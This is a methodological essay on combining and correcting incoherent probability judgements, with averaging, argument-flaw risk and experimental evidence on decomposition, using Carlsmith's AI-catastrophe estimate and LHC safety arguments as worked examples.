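The first row assumes that a direct estimate of a small risk is as likely to be ten points off as a premise near 50%. But an estimate of 12% is rarely ten points too high, and one of 5% can't be. Lindley and colleagues also think errors are more nearly constant in log odds, and they suggest using that scale for small probabilities. On that scale, the forecaster's two answers count about equally. The calculation also adjusts the premises, with the largest changes to the two she had put at 40%, which rise to about 47%.

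The choice of scale matters for lists too. One person gave Lindley and colleagues probabilities for five causes of his own death, which added up to only 83%. Ordinary least squares with equal weights makes up the missing 17 points by adding 3.4 to each. If one of the five had been a catastrophe that he put at 0.2%, the same correction would have raised it eighteenfold, to 3.6%, even though the errors probably lay in the larger numbers. Least squares in log odds would have left the 0.2% almost unchanged.

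Carlsmith's six-premise version gives 5.1% and his shorter, broader one gives 4.6%, but the broader one should be at least as probable as the other. If both answers get equal weight, the smallest adjustment that fixes this sets both to 4.8%. The result is the same whether the adjustment is measured in percentage points or log odds, because the two answers are so close.

This repair is coherent but hard to believe. If both probabilities are 4.8%, a catastrophe without strong incentives to build APS systems has zero probability, and Carlsmith thinks it has some chance. Least squares picks the nearest coherent pair, which is on the edge of what the rules allow. A forecaster who thinks such catastrophes add half a percentage point can require that difference as well. The nearest pair is then 4.6% for the six premises and 5.1% for the shorter version, the reverse of the original figures.

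With a large set of judgements, a computer can search for coherent probabilities close to the original estimates. Osherson, Lane and colleagues did this in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* for students who had estimated the chances of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but the program found a coherent set close to each student's.

Least squares treats large errors as very rare, so one extreme answer can shift the result a lot. *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, which deals with several people's estimates of an uncertain quantity, replaces the usual normal distribution with a t-distribution. A t-distribution allows for occasional large errors, so an answer far from the others has less influence.

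### Averaging small probabilities

When two formulations concern exactly the same event and seem equally reliable, the forecaster can average their estimates. For small probabilities, she has to decide whether to average the percentages or the log odds.

| Two answers | Average of the percentages | Average of the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 30% | 29% |
| 0.2% and 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
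| 0.002% and 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.07% |

In the middle row, the average of the percentages is almost twice the average of the log odds. The average of the percentages is never less than half of the higher answer, however low the other answer is. Dividing the lower answer by a hundred, as in the last row, hardly changes this average, but it reduces the average of the log odds to a tenth. A single absurdly low answer can therefore pull the average of the log odds close to 0%, and an answer of exactly 0% would make it 0%.

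The better choice depends on why the answers differ. Suppose the forecaster based every answer on the same evidence, and her odds are as likely to be, say, three times too high as three times too low. She should then average the log odds, because the errors tend to cancel.

A forecaster's answers may differ because they come from two models of the world, only one of which is right. Suppose the risk is 0.2% if AI developers can correct their mistakes as they go and 2.4% if they can't, and she thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her overall estimate should then be the average of the percentages, 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 2.4% = 1.3%. Averaging the log odds would be a mistake here, because the two figures are correct probabilities for different cases, not flawed estimates of the same probability. She should make the disputed fact, whether developers can correct their mistakes as they go, a premise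 of her argument.

### How much error averaging removes

Averages help because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors are correlated, less of them cancels. Take *k* estimates whose errors all have the same variance, with a correlation of *r* between any two. The sum of the errors contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each *r* times as large as a variance. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average, as a share of the variance of one estimate:

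(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

| Number of estimates | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 82% | 100% |

Averaging three estimates with a correlation of 0.8 leaves 87% of the variance of a single estimate, so the typical error is only about 7% smaller. Adding more estimates with the same correlation cannot bring the variance below 80%.

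An example from Lindley and colleagues shows why correlation is easy to overlook. Someone gives a major energy crisis a 70% chance. He also gives it a 50% chance if new methods of using solar power appear and an 80% chance if they don't, and everyone agrees that the two cases are equally likely. His conditional answers imply 65%, and least squares combines this with the 70% to give 67%. If his errors are independent, this estimate has a third of the variance of a single answer. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is still 67% but has two thirds of the variance of a single answer, so he could easily think it much more precise than it is.

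The usual weighting by inverse variance can make this worse. In the lighting example, Brown and Lindley give the 2 billion estimate a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, and the 4 billion estimate one of plus or minus 40%. The intervals, 1.6 to 2.4 billion and 2.4 to 5.6 billion, barely meet. The weighted estimate is 2.1 billion, with an interval from about 1.7 to 2.5 billion. That is slightly narrower than either original interval, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of two. Brown and Lindley object that the formula doesn't account for how far apart the estimates are. A forecaster who finds a gap like this should widen her interval, because at least one of her original intervals was probably too narrow.

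Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the estimates share. If every formulation leads the forecaster to underestimate the odds by a factor of three, the average will be too low by the same factor.

### Remembered answers

Lindley and colleagues note that a person can't easily give independent estimates of the same probability, because she remembers her earlier thoughts and answers. If she adjusts her second answer to match the first, the two answers have a correlation of 1 and the second adds no information.

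A partial adjustment is nearly as bad. Suppose her fresh judgements would have independent errors, but she moves the second 80% of the way towards the answer she remembers. The average of her two answers then keeps 82% of the variance of a single answer, compared with 50% if she had left the second alone. The gap between the answers also shrinks to a fifth of its size, so a difference of 1.0 in log odds (a factor of 2.7 in the odds) becomes 0.2, which she may dismiss as noise. Carlsmith had his six premise probabilities in mind when he wrote the shorter version, so the average of 4.8% is hardly more reliable than his original 5.1%.

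A delay between formulations lets the forecaster forget some of the numbers and makes the same mood less likely to affect both answers. She should note any important news that arrives in between, because new evidence would be a good reason for a different answer.

She can also write down both sets of premise probabilities and have a colleague or a spreadsheet multiply them only when both sets are final, so that she can't steer the second total towards the first. This doesn't stop her from copying individual numbers, so it works best when the premises differ. Both of Carlsmith's versions start with the same 65% that APS systems will be feasible, and any error in that number affects both totals.

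A second person has different memories and moods, and usually some different biases. But two people who have read the same report may both overlook what its author overlooked. The pair will learn more if one of them writes a new formulation before seeing the original argument.

With a larger group, a forecaster could give more weight to the people whose own answers fit together best, an approach that Collins, Mandel and colleagues examine in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. This requires some care with arguments of this kind, because the 13 superforecasters who apparently got their overall figure by multiplying would all receive the highest coherence scores, however good or bad their premise probabilities were.

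### When the argument itself may be wrong

A forecast based on an argument is conditional on the argument being sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write this out with X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A report that calculates a risk provides only P(X given A), the probability of the catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she gives the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility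 that the argument is flawed.

The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are not bad enough to retract. The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate, and they admit that people usually have very little idea what number to use.

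Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, extra uncertainty might lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but they point out that when the calculated risk is close to zero, practically any alternative is higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* gives an extreme case of this.

In a talk reported in that 2017 article, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a million, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were also one in a million, the total risk would be about 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times that bound.

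For larger estimates, the correction is proportionally smaller and can go either way. If Carlsmith's argument has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed, his 5.1% estimate becomes 4.3% for someone who would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 8.1% for someone who would otherwise put it at 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% for transformative AGI by 2043 is more sensitive to the correction. If their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of such AGI is 20% if it is, the estimate rises to 2.4%.

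Restating an argument can expose a slip in one premise, but not a flaw that every version shares. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven had such a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could be alive to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. Splitting the original argument into thirty premises, merging it into three or reversing them all would not have exposed the flaw, because every version would have relied on the same evidence in the same way.

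Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments instead, and praise a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing so. Its first argument is that any such black hole should quickly decay. If that is wrong, a black hole that didn't decay would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that is wrong too, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars show that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly can't exist, since they would already have destroyed those stars. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. To check Carlsmith's 5% in this way, a forecaster would need an estimate that doesn't depend on his premises, such as one based on how often earlier technologies escaped their makers' control.

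## Whether decomposition and coherence improve accuracy

A forecaster can make her answers agree without making them more accurate. Researchers need questions whose answers they can check to test whether splitting a question, answering it twice or removing contradictions improves accuracy. Most of the questions they have used are about quantities, such as the size of the tobacco harvest.

The experiments bear on three easily confused claims: coherent people tend to be accurate, making incoherent answers coherent improves their accuracy, and restating an argument improves its author's estimate. A forecaster who checks her own work by restating it relies mostly on the third claim, which has the least evidence.

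### Splitting quantities into parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School up to five questions. About half the students estimated each answer directly, and the rest answered a series of smaller questions, whose answers the researchers combined. For example, to estimate how many students dropped out of American high schools in 1969, the second group estimated the US population, the percentage of people in education, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of those who dropped out.

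The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the correct answer by the smaller. If the correct answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both have an error of 5. The table shows the median error in three groups of students, first for direct estimates and then for split ones.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
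| High school dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
| Polaroid colour films used | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | not asked | 831 → 148 | 351 → 185 |

Splitting gave a worse result in only one of the 13 comparisons, and it prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates. The exact figures are unreliable because only about 25 people answered each version in each group.

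The dropout question is the most similar to Carlsmith's argument, because each percentage applies only to the people left from the previous step, just as each premise probability assumes the earlier premises. Splitting this question more than halved the median error in two groups and made no difference in the third. But students know a good deal about schools, and the researchers had chosen parts that people had fairly good information about. Forecasters also usually have to write their own premises. When 11 students split two problems themselves, they did slightly worse than 11 who received a ready-made version, though the difference could easily be chance.

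Almost twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, argued that splitting helps only when the answer is an extreme number that people know little about. They tested this on 280 people who answered advertisements in a student newspaper in Oregon. The table gives the geometric mean error for each question.

| Question | Correct answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
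| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
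| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large numbers, though only three of the reductions were statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios, the natural way to compare them, gives a median gain of about fourfold. For the four small numbers, splitting typically made the error about 1.5 times as large.

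The average error of 1.9 for car accidents is also hard to believe. According to the paper's own quartiles, a quarter of the split estimates were too low by a factor of at least 20 and another quarter were too high by a factor of at least 2.6, so the average error must have been at least about 2.7. An error of 2.7 would still be far better than 93.

### When splitting helps

Errors in a product multiply. Suppose someone splits a question into three parts and is typically wrong by a factor of two on each. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. If she overestimates all three by a factor of two, the product is eight times too high. Either result is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 20, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 1.8.

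The question about Argentine immigration shows how splitting can fail. The split version included the US population, and the median guess for that was off by a factor of almost two. People also disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the final answer, so splitting replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. The middle half of the estimates covered a tenfold range when people answered directly and about a 140-fold range when they split the question.

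MacGregor and Armstrong suggest comparing these ranges before choosing a method, and keeping the direct estimates if people agree more closely on them. Forecasters could make this comparison for a catastrophe, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But people can agree on a wrong answer. Half of the direct estimates for car accidents lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, while the correct figure was 24.1 million.

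*Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found no significant gain in accuracy from decomposition. Participants estimated unfamiliar almanac quantities either directly or from parts, giving a best guess and a range. It made no difference whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. MacGregor and Armstrong report that these participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so difficult parts don't seem to explain the result.

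The direction of the errors did change. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, and many correct answers lay above the value they were 99% sure the quantity wouldn't exceed. People who estimated the parts tended to guess too high, and many correct answers lay below the value they were 99% sure the quantity would exceed. If a forecaster's two formulations are biased in opposite directions like this, the average of her two answers may be better than either one, but she can't tell from the gap between them alone that the biases are opposite.

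Splitting a question into smaller ones also does little to reduce overconfidence. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment, people who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. People who answered the smaller questions expected 33%, but 9% were.

### Splitting probabilities

These studies concern quantities, but a forecaster with a list of premises is multiplying probabilities. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) tested that case more directly in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*. They asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events that required more than one thing to happen. They then calculated the compound probabilities from the probabilities the same people gave for the separate events, including conditional probabilities.

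The calculated forecasts were no better than the direct ones at calibration or at separating events that happened from those that didn't. Wright and colleagues conclude that people may do just as well by judging a compound event in one step. This is one small study of untrained forecasters, but it tests nearly the same method as Carlsmith's, and it doesn't support the idea that multiplying is better in general. It also gives little support to the multiple-stage fallacy, since multiplying apparently did no worse. The results are a reason to be careful about writing extreme probabilities as odds, because 29 of the 36 people were better calibrated when they gave ordinary probabilities.

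Another way of splitting a probability has done better. In the experiments reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by considering a related event. The calculation uses both possibilities for that event:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The traveller who has to change trains could use this to estimate her chance of missing the connection. She has already estimated a 20% chance that the first train is late and a 50% chance of missing the connection if it is, so she only needs to add the probability of missing it when the first train is on time. If that is 5%, the total is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%.

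Answers calculated this way were more accurate than direct ones, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. The study attributes this to the arithmetic, which reduces random errors and moderates answers that are too extreme. Each calculated answer is a weighted average of two conditional probabilities, so it always lies between them.

A chain of premises has the opposite effect, because multiplying the probabilities of uncertain premises gives a number lower than any of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for asking what happens when a premise is false than for multiplying more premises. The benefit may also be smaller for rare events. Less extreme answers help with general knowledge because many people are too confident about it, but if the correct probability is 0.1%, a less extreme answer could easily be worse.

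### Two answers from one person

Averaging two estimates from the same person can also improve accuracy. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people the same general knowledge questions twice. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) report that a delay between the two answers made the errors more independent and increased the gain from averaging, presumably because people had forgotten some of what they first thought.

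Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get the same benefit without waiting. Bownds (2009), in *How to enhance the wisdom of one*, describes their experiment, in which 101 students in Basel dated 40 historical events. After their first estimates, some students considered which of their assumptions might be wrong and made new estimates based on somewhat different knowledge. Others gave their best estimate twice. The first procedure, which Herzog and Hertwig call *dialectical bootstrapping*, is the closest thing in these experiments to restating an argument.

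The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that for students who had questioned their assumptions, the average of the two estimates was 4.1% more accurate than the first, and 72% of these students benefited. For those who had only repeated the task, the gain was 0.3%.

The commentary *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* disputes that the instructions made the difference. Someone who gives the same date twice can't gain anything from averaging, and Herzog and Hertwig's measure of accuracy depends on how often this happens. On measures without this problem, the difference between the groups disappears. The commentary suggests that people may have some idea of when they can't improve on their first answer, and repeat it unless told to change it. It doesn't dispute that averaging helps, and Herzog and Hertwig (2013) later listed eight studies, including their own,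 in which it did.

Two estimates of a date can fall on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging them can cancel some of the error. If someone dates a battle to 1700 and then to 1800, and the correct year is 1760, her errors are 60 and 40 years, but the average, 1750, is off by only 10. Two probabilities for a yes-or-no event can't fall on opposite sides of the outcome, because the outcome corresponds to either 0% or 100%.

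If a forecaster puts a risk at 5% and then at 15%, and nothing happens, her errors are 5 and 15 percentage points. The average of her two forecasts has an error of 10, exactly the mean of the two. Averaging helps slightly with squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily. The two forecasts score 0.0025 and 0.0225, with a mean of 0.0125, while their average scores 0.01. Averaging may still bring her much closer to the correct probability if that was between 5% and 15%, but she can't tell this from the outcome.

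### Are coherent people more accurate?

Wright and colleagues expected coherent forecasters to be better calibrated, but found no close relationship between coherence and calibration. Collins and colleagues reply that early studies of this kind had too few participants to detect one. They point to a large geopolitical forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, the most accurate 2%, also did better than others on tests of logical coherence.

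If coherent people are more accurate, a group should benefit from giving them more weight. Karvetski and colleagues tried this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, published in 2013. In two experiments, 58 students judged four statements on each of 60 topics. On the moon landing, for example, they gave probabilities that the first person to set foot on the moon:

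- was Neil Armstrong
- was Buzz Aldrin
- was either Armstrong or Aldrin
- was not Armstrong

The probability that Armstrong was the first person on the moon and the probability that Aldrin was should add up to the probability that it was either of them. Karvetski and colleagues measured how far each student's answers departed from this rule and gave more weight to students who came closer to it. In data from two studies, they report accuracy improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

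The most effective version left out the fourth statement, "not Armstrong". People often answer 50% when they have no idea, and 50% for both "Armstrong" and "not Armstrong" is coherent. But 50% for each of "Armstrong", "Aldrin" and "either" is incoherent, because the first two add up to 100%, so "either" should be 100%.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data using absolute errors. In the best case, with groups of 100 and weights that very strongly favoured the most coherent students, weighting reduced the error by 21.4% compared with a simple average. They tried many combinations of settings, so a forecaster choosing settings in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

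Weighting worked better when the statements on a topic were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were adjacent. Anyone who understands the rule can make the numbers add up when the statements are together. If dozens of unrelated questions separate them, a student is unlikely to remember her earlier numbers, but one who knows that the answer is Armstrong will still give coherent answers. Collins and colleagues therefore think that coherence identified the students who knew the answer.

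This explains why coherence on one topic was a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics improved accuracy only slightly when the statements were spread out, and hardly at all when they were together. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* also found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones.

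There is some evidence that coherence improves the accuracy of real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used almost half a million probabilities from about 16,000 people on events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Making the probabilities coherent improved accuracy, and giving more weight to people who seemed credible improved it further.

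Coherence might help identify people who know a fact, such as who first walked on the moon, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070. On that question, coherence may still identify people who reason carefully, or it may only identify those who used a spreadsheet to keep their numbers consistent.

### Correcting incoherent answers

Making a set of answers coherent can improve their accuracy even if people who give coherent answers are no better informed than others. The forecaster from the previous section gave an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. Least squares changes her answers to 65% and 35%. The table compares the total squared error of her original and adjusted answers.

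| | Original answers | Corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.250 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.6² + 0.7² = 0.850 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 |

The correction reduces the total by 0.005 whatever the outcome, which is the sum of the squared changes, 0.05² + 0.05². Collins and colleagues cite a proof that correction always improves accuracy when the rules involve only adding and subtracting.

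The guarantee covers the total but not each answer. If the event doesn't happen, the 65% is less accurate than the original 60%, and the improvement in the other answer makes up for it. For a forecaster who cares only about the probability of catastrophe, the correction may therefore move that number in the wrong direction. The guarantee also doesn't apply automatically to adjustments of premise probabilities, because the chain rule multiplies those probabilities.

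Corrections can be large when people are very incoherent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked 50 British intelligence analysts which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts learned each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Half used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method intelligence agencies teach, in which the analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis.

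The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% for analysts who used the method and 154% for the others, much as support theory predicts. The same analysts judged whether the man was from a friendly or a hostile tribe, and those two probabilities added up to 95% and 98% in the two groups. The method didn't improve accuracy, and the analysts who used it did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance.

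Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. The average error fell 35%, from 23 to 15 percentage points. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Giving the more coherent analysts more weight made the result slightly worse.

The same correction reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar proportion, from 33 to 21 points, so most of the gain came from removing an obvious excess rather than from the analysts' knowledge. The researchers calculated that the correct probabilities were about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's error after correction. Ignoring all 12 characteristics and using the tribes' population shares would have produced an error of 9.5 points, almost as low as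 that of the 50 analysts' averaged estimates.

The test also favoured coherence, because the researchers scored the analysts against probabilities calculated from the information the analysts were given, not actual outcomes. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* used both forecasts and events with known probabilities, and found that correction always improved accuracy.

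Forecasters such as Carlsmith leave much less to correct. Replacing both of his totals, 5.14% and 4.55%, with their average of 4.845% would reduce the total squared error by only about 0.00002 if no catastrophe happens. He will gain something substantial from the comparison only if the mismatch makes him rethink a premise.

### Consistency checks for AI forecasters

Researchers can check thousands of an AI system's forecasts for coherence without waiting for the outcomes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* as a way to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't verify. They found that GPT-4, then a leading language model, predicted that sports records would improve and later get worse. A record can't get worse, so at least one of those predictions had to be wrong.

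They also found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. Chess engines can play far better than any human, so a forecaster can be incoherent in places and still be very good.

Paleka and colleagues, whose method of generating and filtering related questions came up earlier, extended these checks to a wider range of forecasts. Four of their checks need no conditional probabilities:

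| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |

The paraphrase check is the closest to restating an argument. The and/or check can catch double-counting. If A has a 30% chance of happening, B has a 20% chance, and the chance of at least one happening is 40%, then the chance of both happening must be 10%.

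A model that answers 50% to every question passes all four checks but is useless for forecasting. A good consistency score is therefore meaningful only with evidence from resolved questions that the model distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. The simplest checks are also becoming less informative, because the newer models that Potash tested in 2026 rarely failed them.

A simple calculation also suggests how much enforcing consistency can improve accuracy by itself. Paleka and colleagues would just count it as a failure if two answers that should add up to 100% added up to 110%. Subtracting five points from each answer is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error by 0.0025 per answer, which is 1% of the 0.25 error of a forecaster who always says 50%. A model could gain more if the inconsistency led it to look for something it had missed, but it could also settle on the worse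 of its two answers.

Language models would be good subjects for an experiment on restatement. A researcher could give a model several formulations of the same question in separate conversations, then give it a single formulation the same number of times, and compare the accuracy of the two average forecasts. If the average across formulations were more accurate, the variety would have to be adding something beyond the benefit of averaging out noise. The result might not apply to people, who think of different things than models do and remember what they wrote.

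### What carries over to catastrophes

MacGregor and Armstrong's results give some support to splitting when a risk is very small. They count tiny numbers as extreme too, such as the chance that an American will die of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. Direct estimates of such numbers tend to be far too high. But their experiment included no tiny probabilities, and a risk of around 5% isn't extreme in this sense. Splitting also helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole, and it isn't obvious that anyone can judge whether a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity better than they can judge the overall risk.

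The guarantee that correction reduces the total squared error applies to catastrophes, because it holds whatever the outcome. The gains from averaging are less certain for catastrophes, because they depend on how independent a person's errors are. Researchers have measured that independence for historical dates and general knowledge but can't measure it for events that have never happened.

None of these experiments tested whether people forecast rare events better after restating an argument in a different number of premises or in the opposite wording. Someone could test this on rare events whose outcomes become known, such as coups or sovereign defaults in particular countries. One group would estimate each probability from two different formulations, some weeks apart, and average the results. The control group would spend the same time answering one formulation twice, since thinking about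 a question again might help by itself.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose the correct probability of each event is 1%, and one method gives 1% while the other gives 3%. On average, the better method's squared error is lower by only 0.0004 per question, and the difference varies a lot between questions because it depends on the few events that happen. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions, with about four of the events happening. Even a clear result would come from events with many precedents, for which forecasters can start from a past frequency, so it would be weaker evidence about a catastrophe with no precedent.
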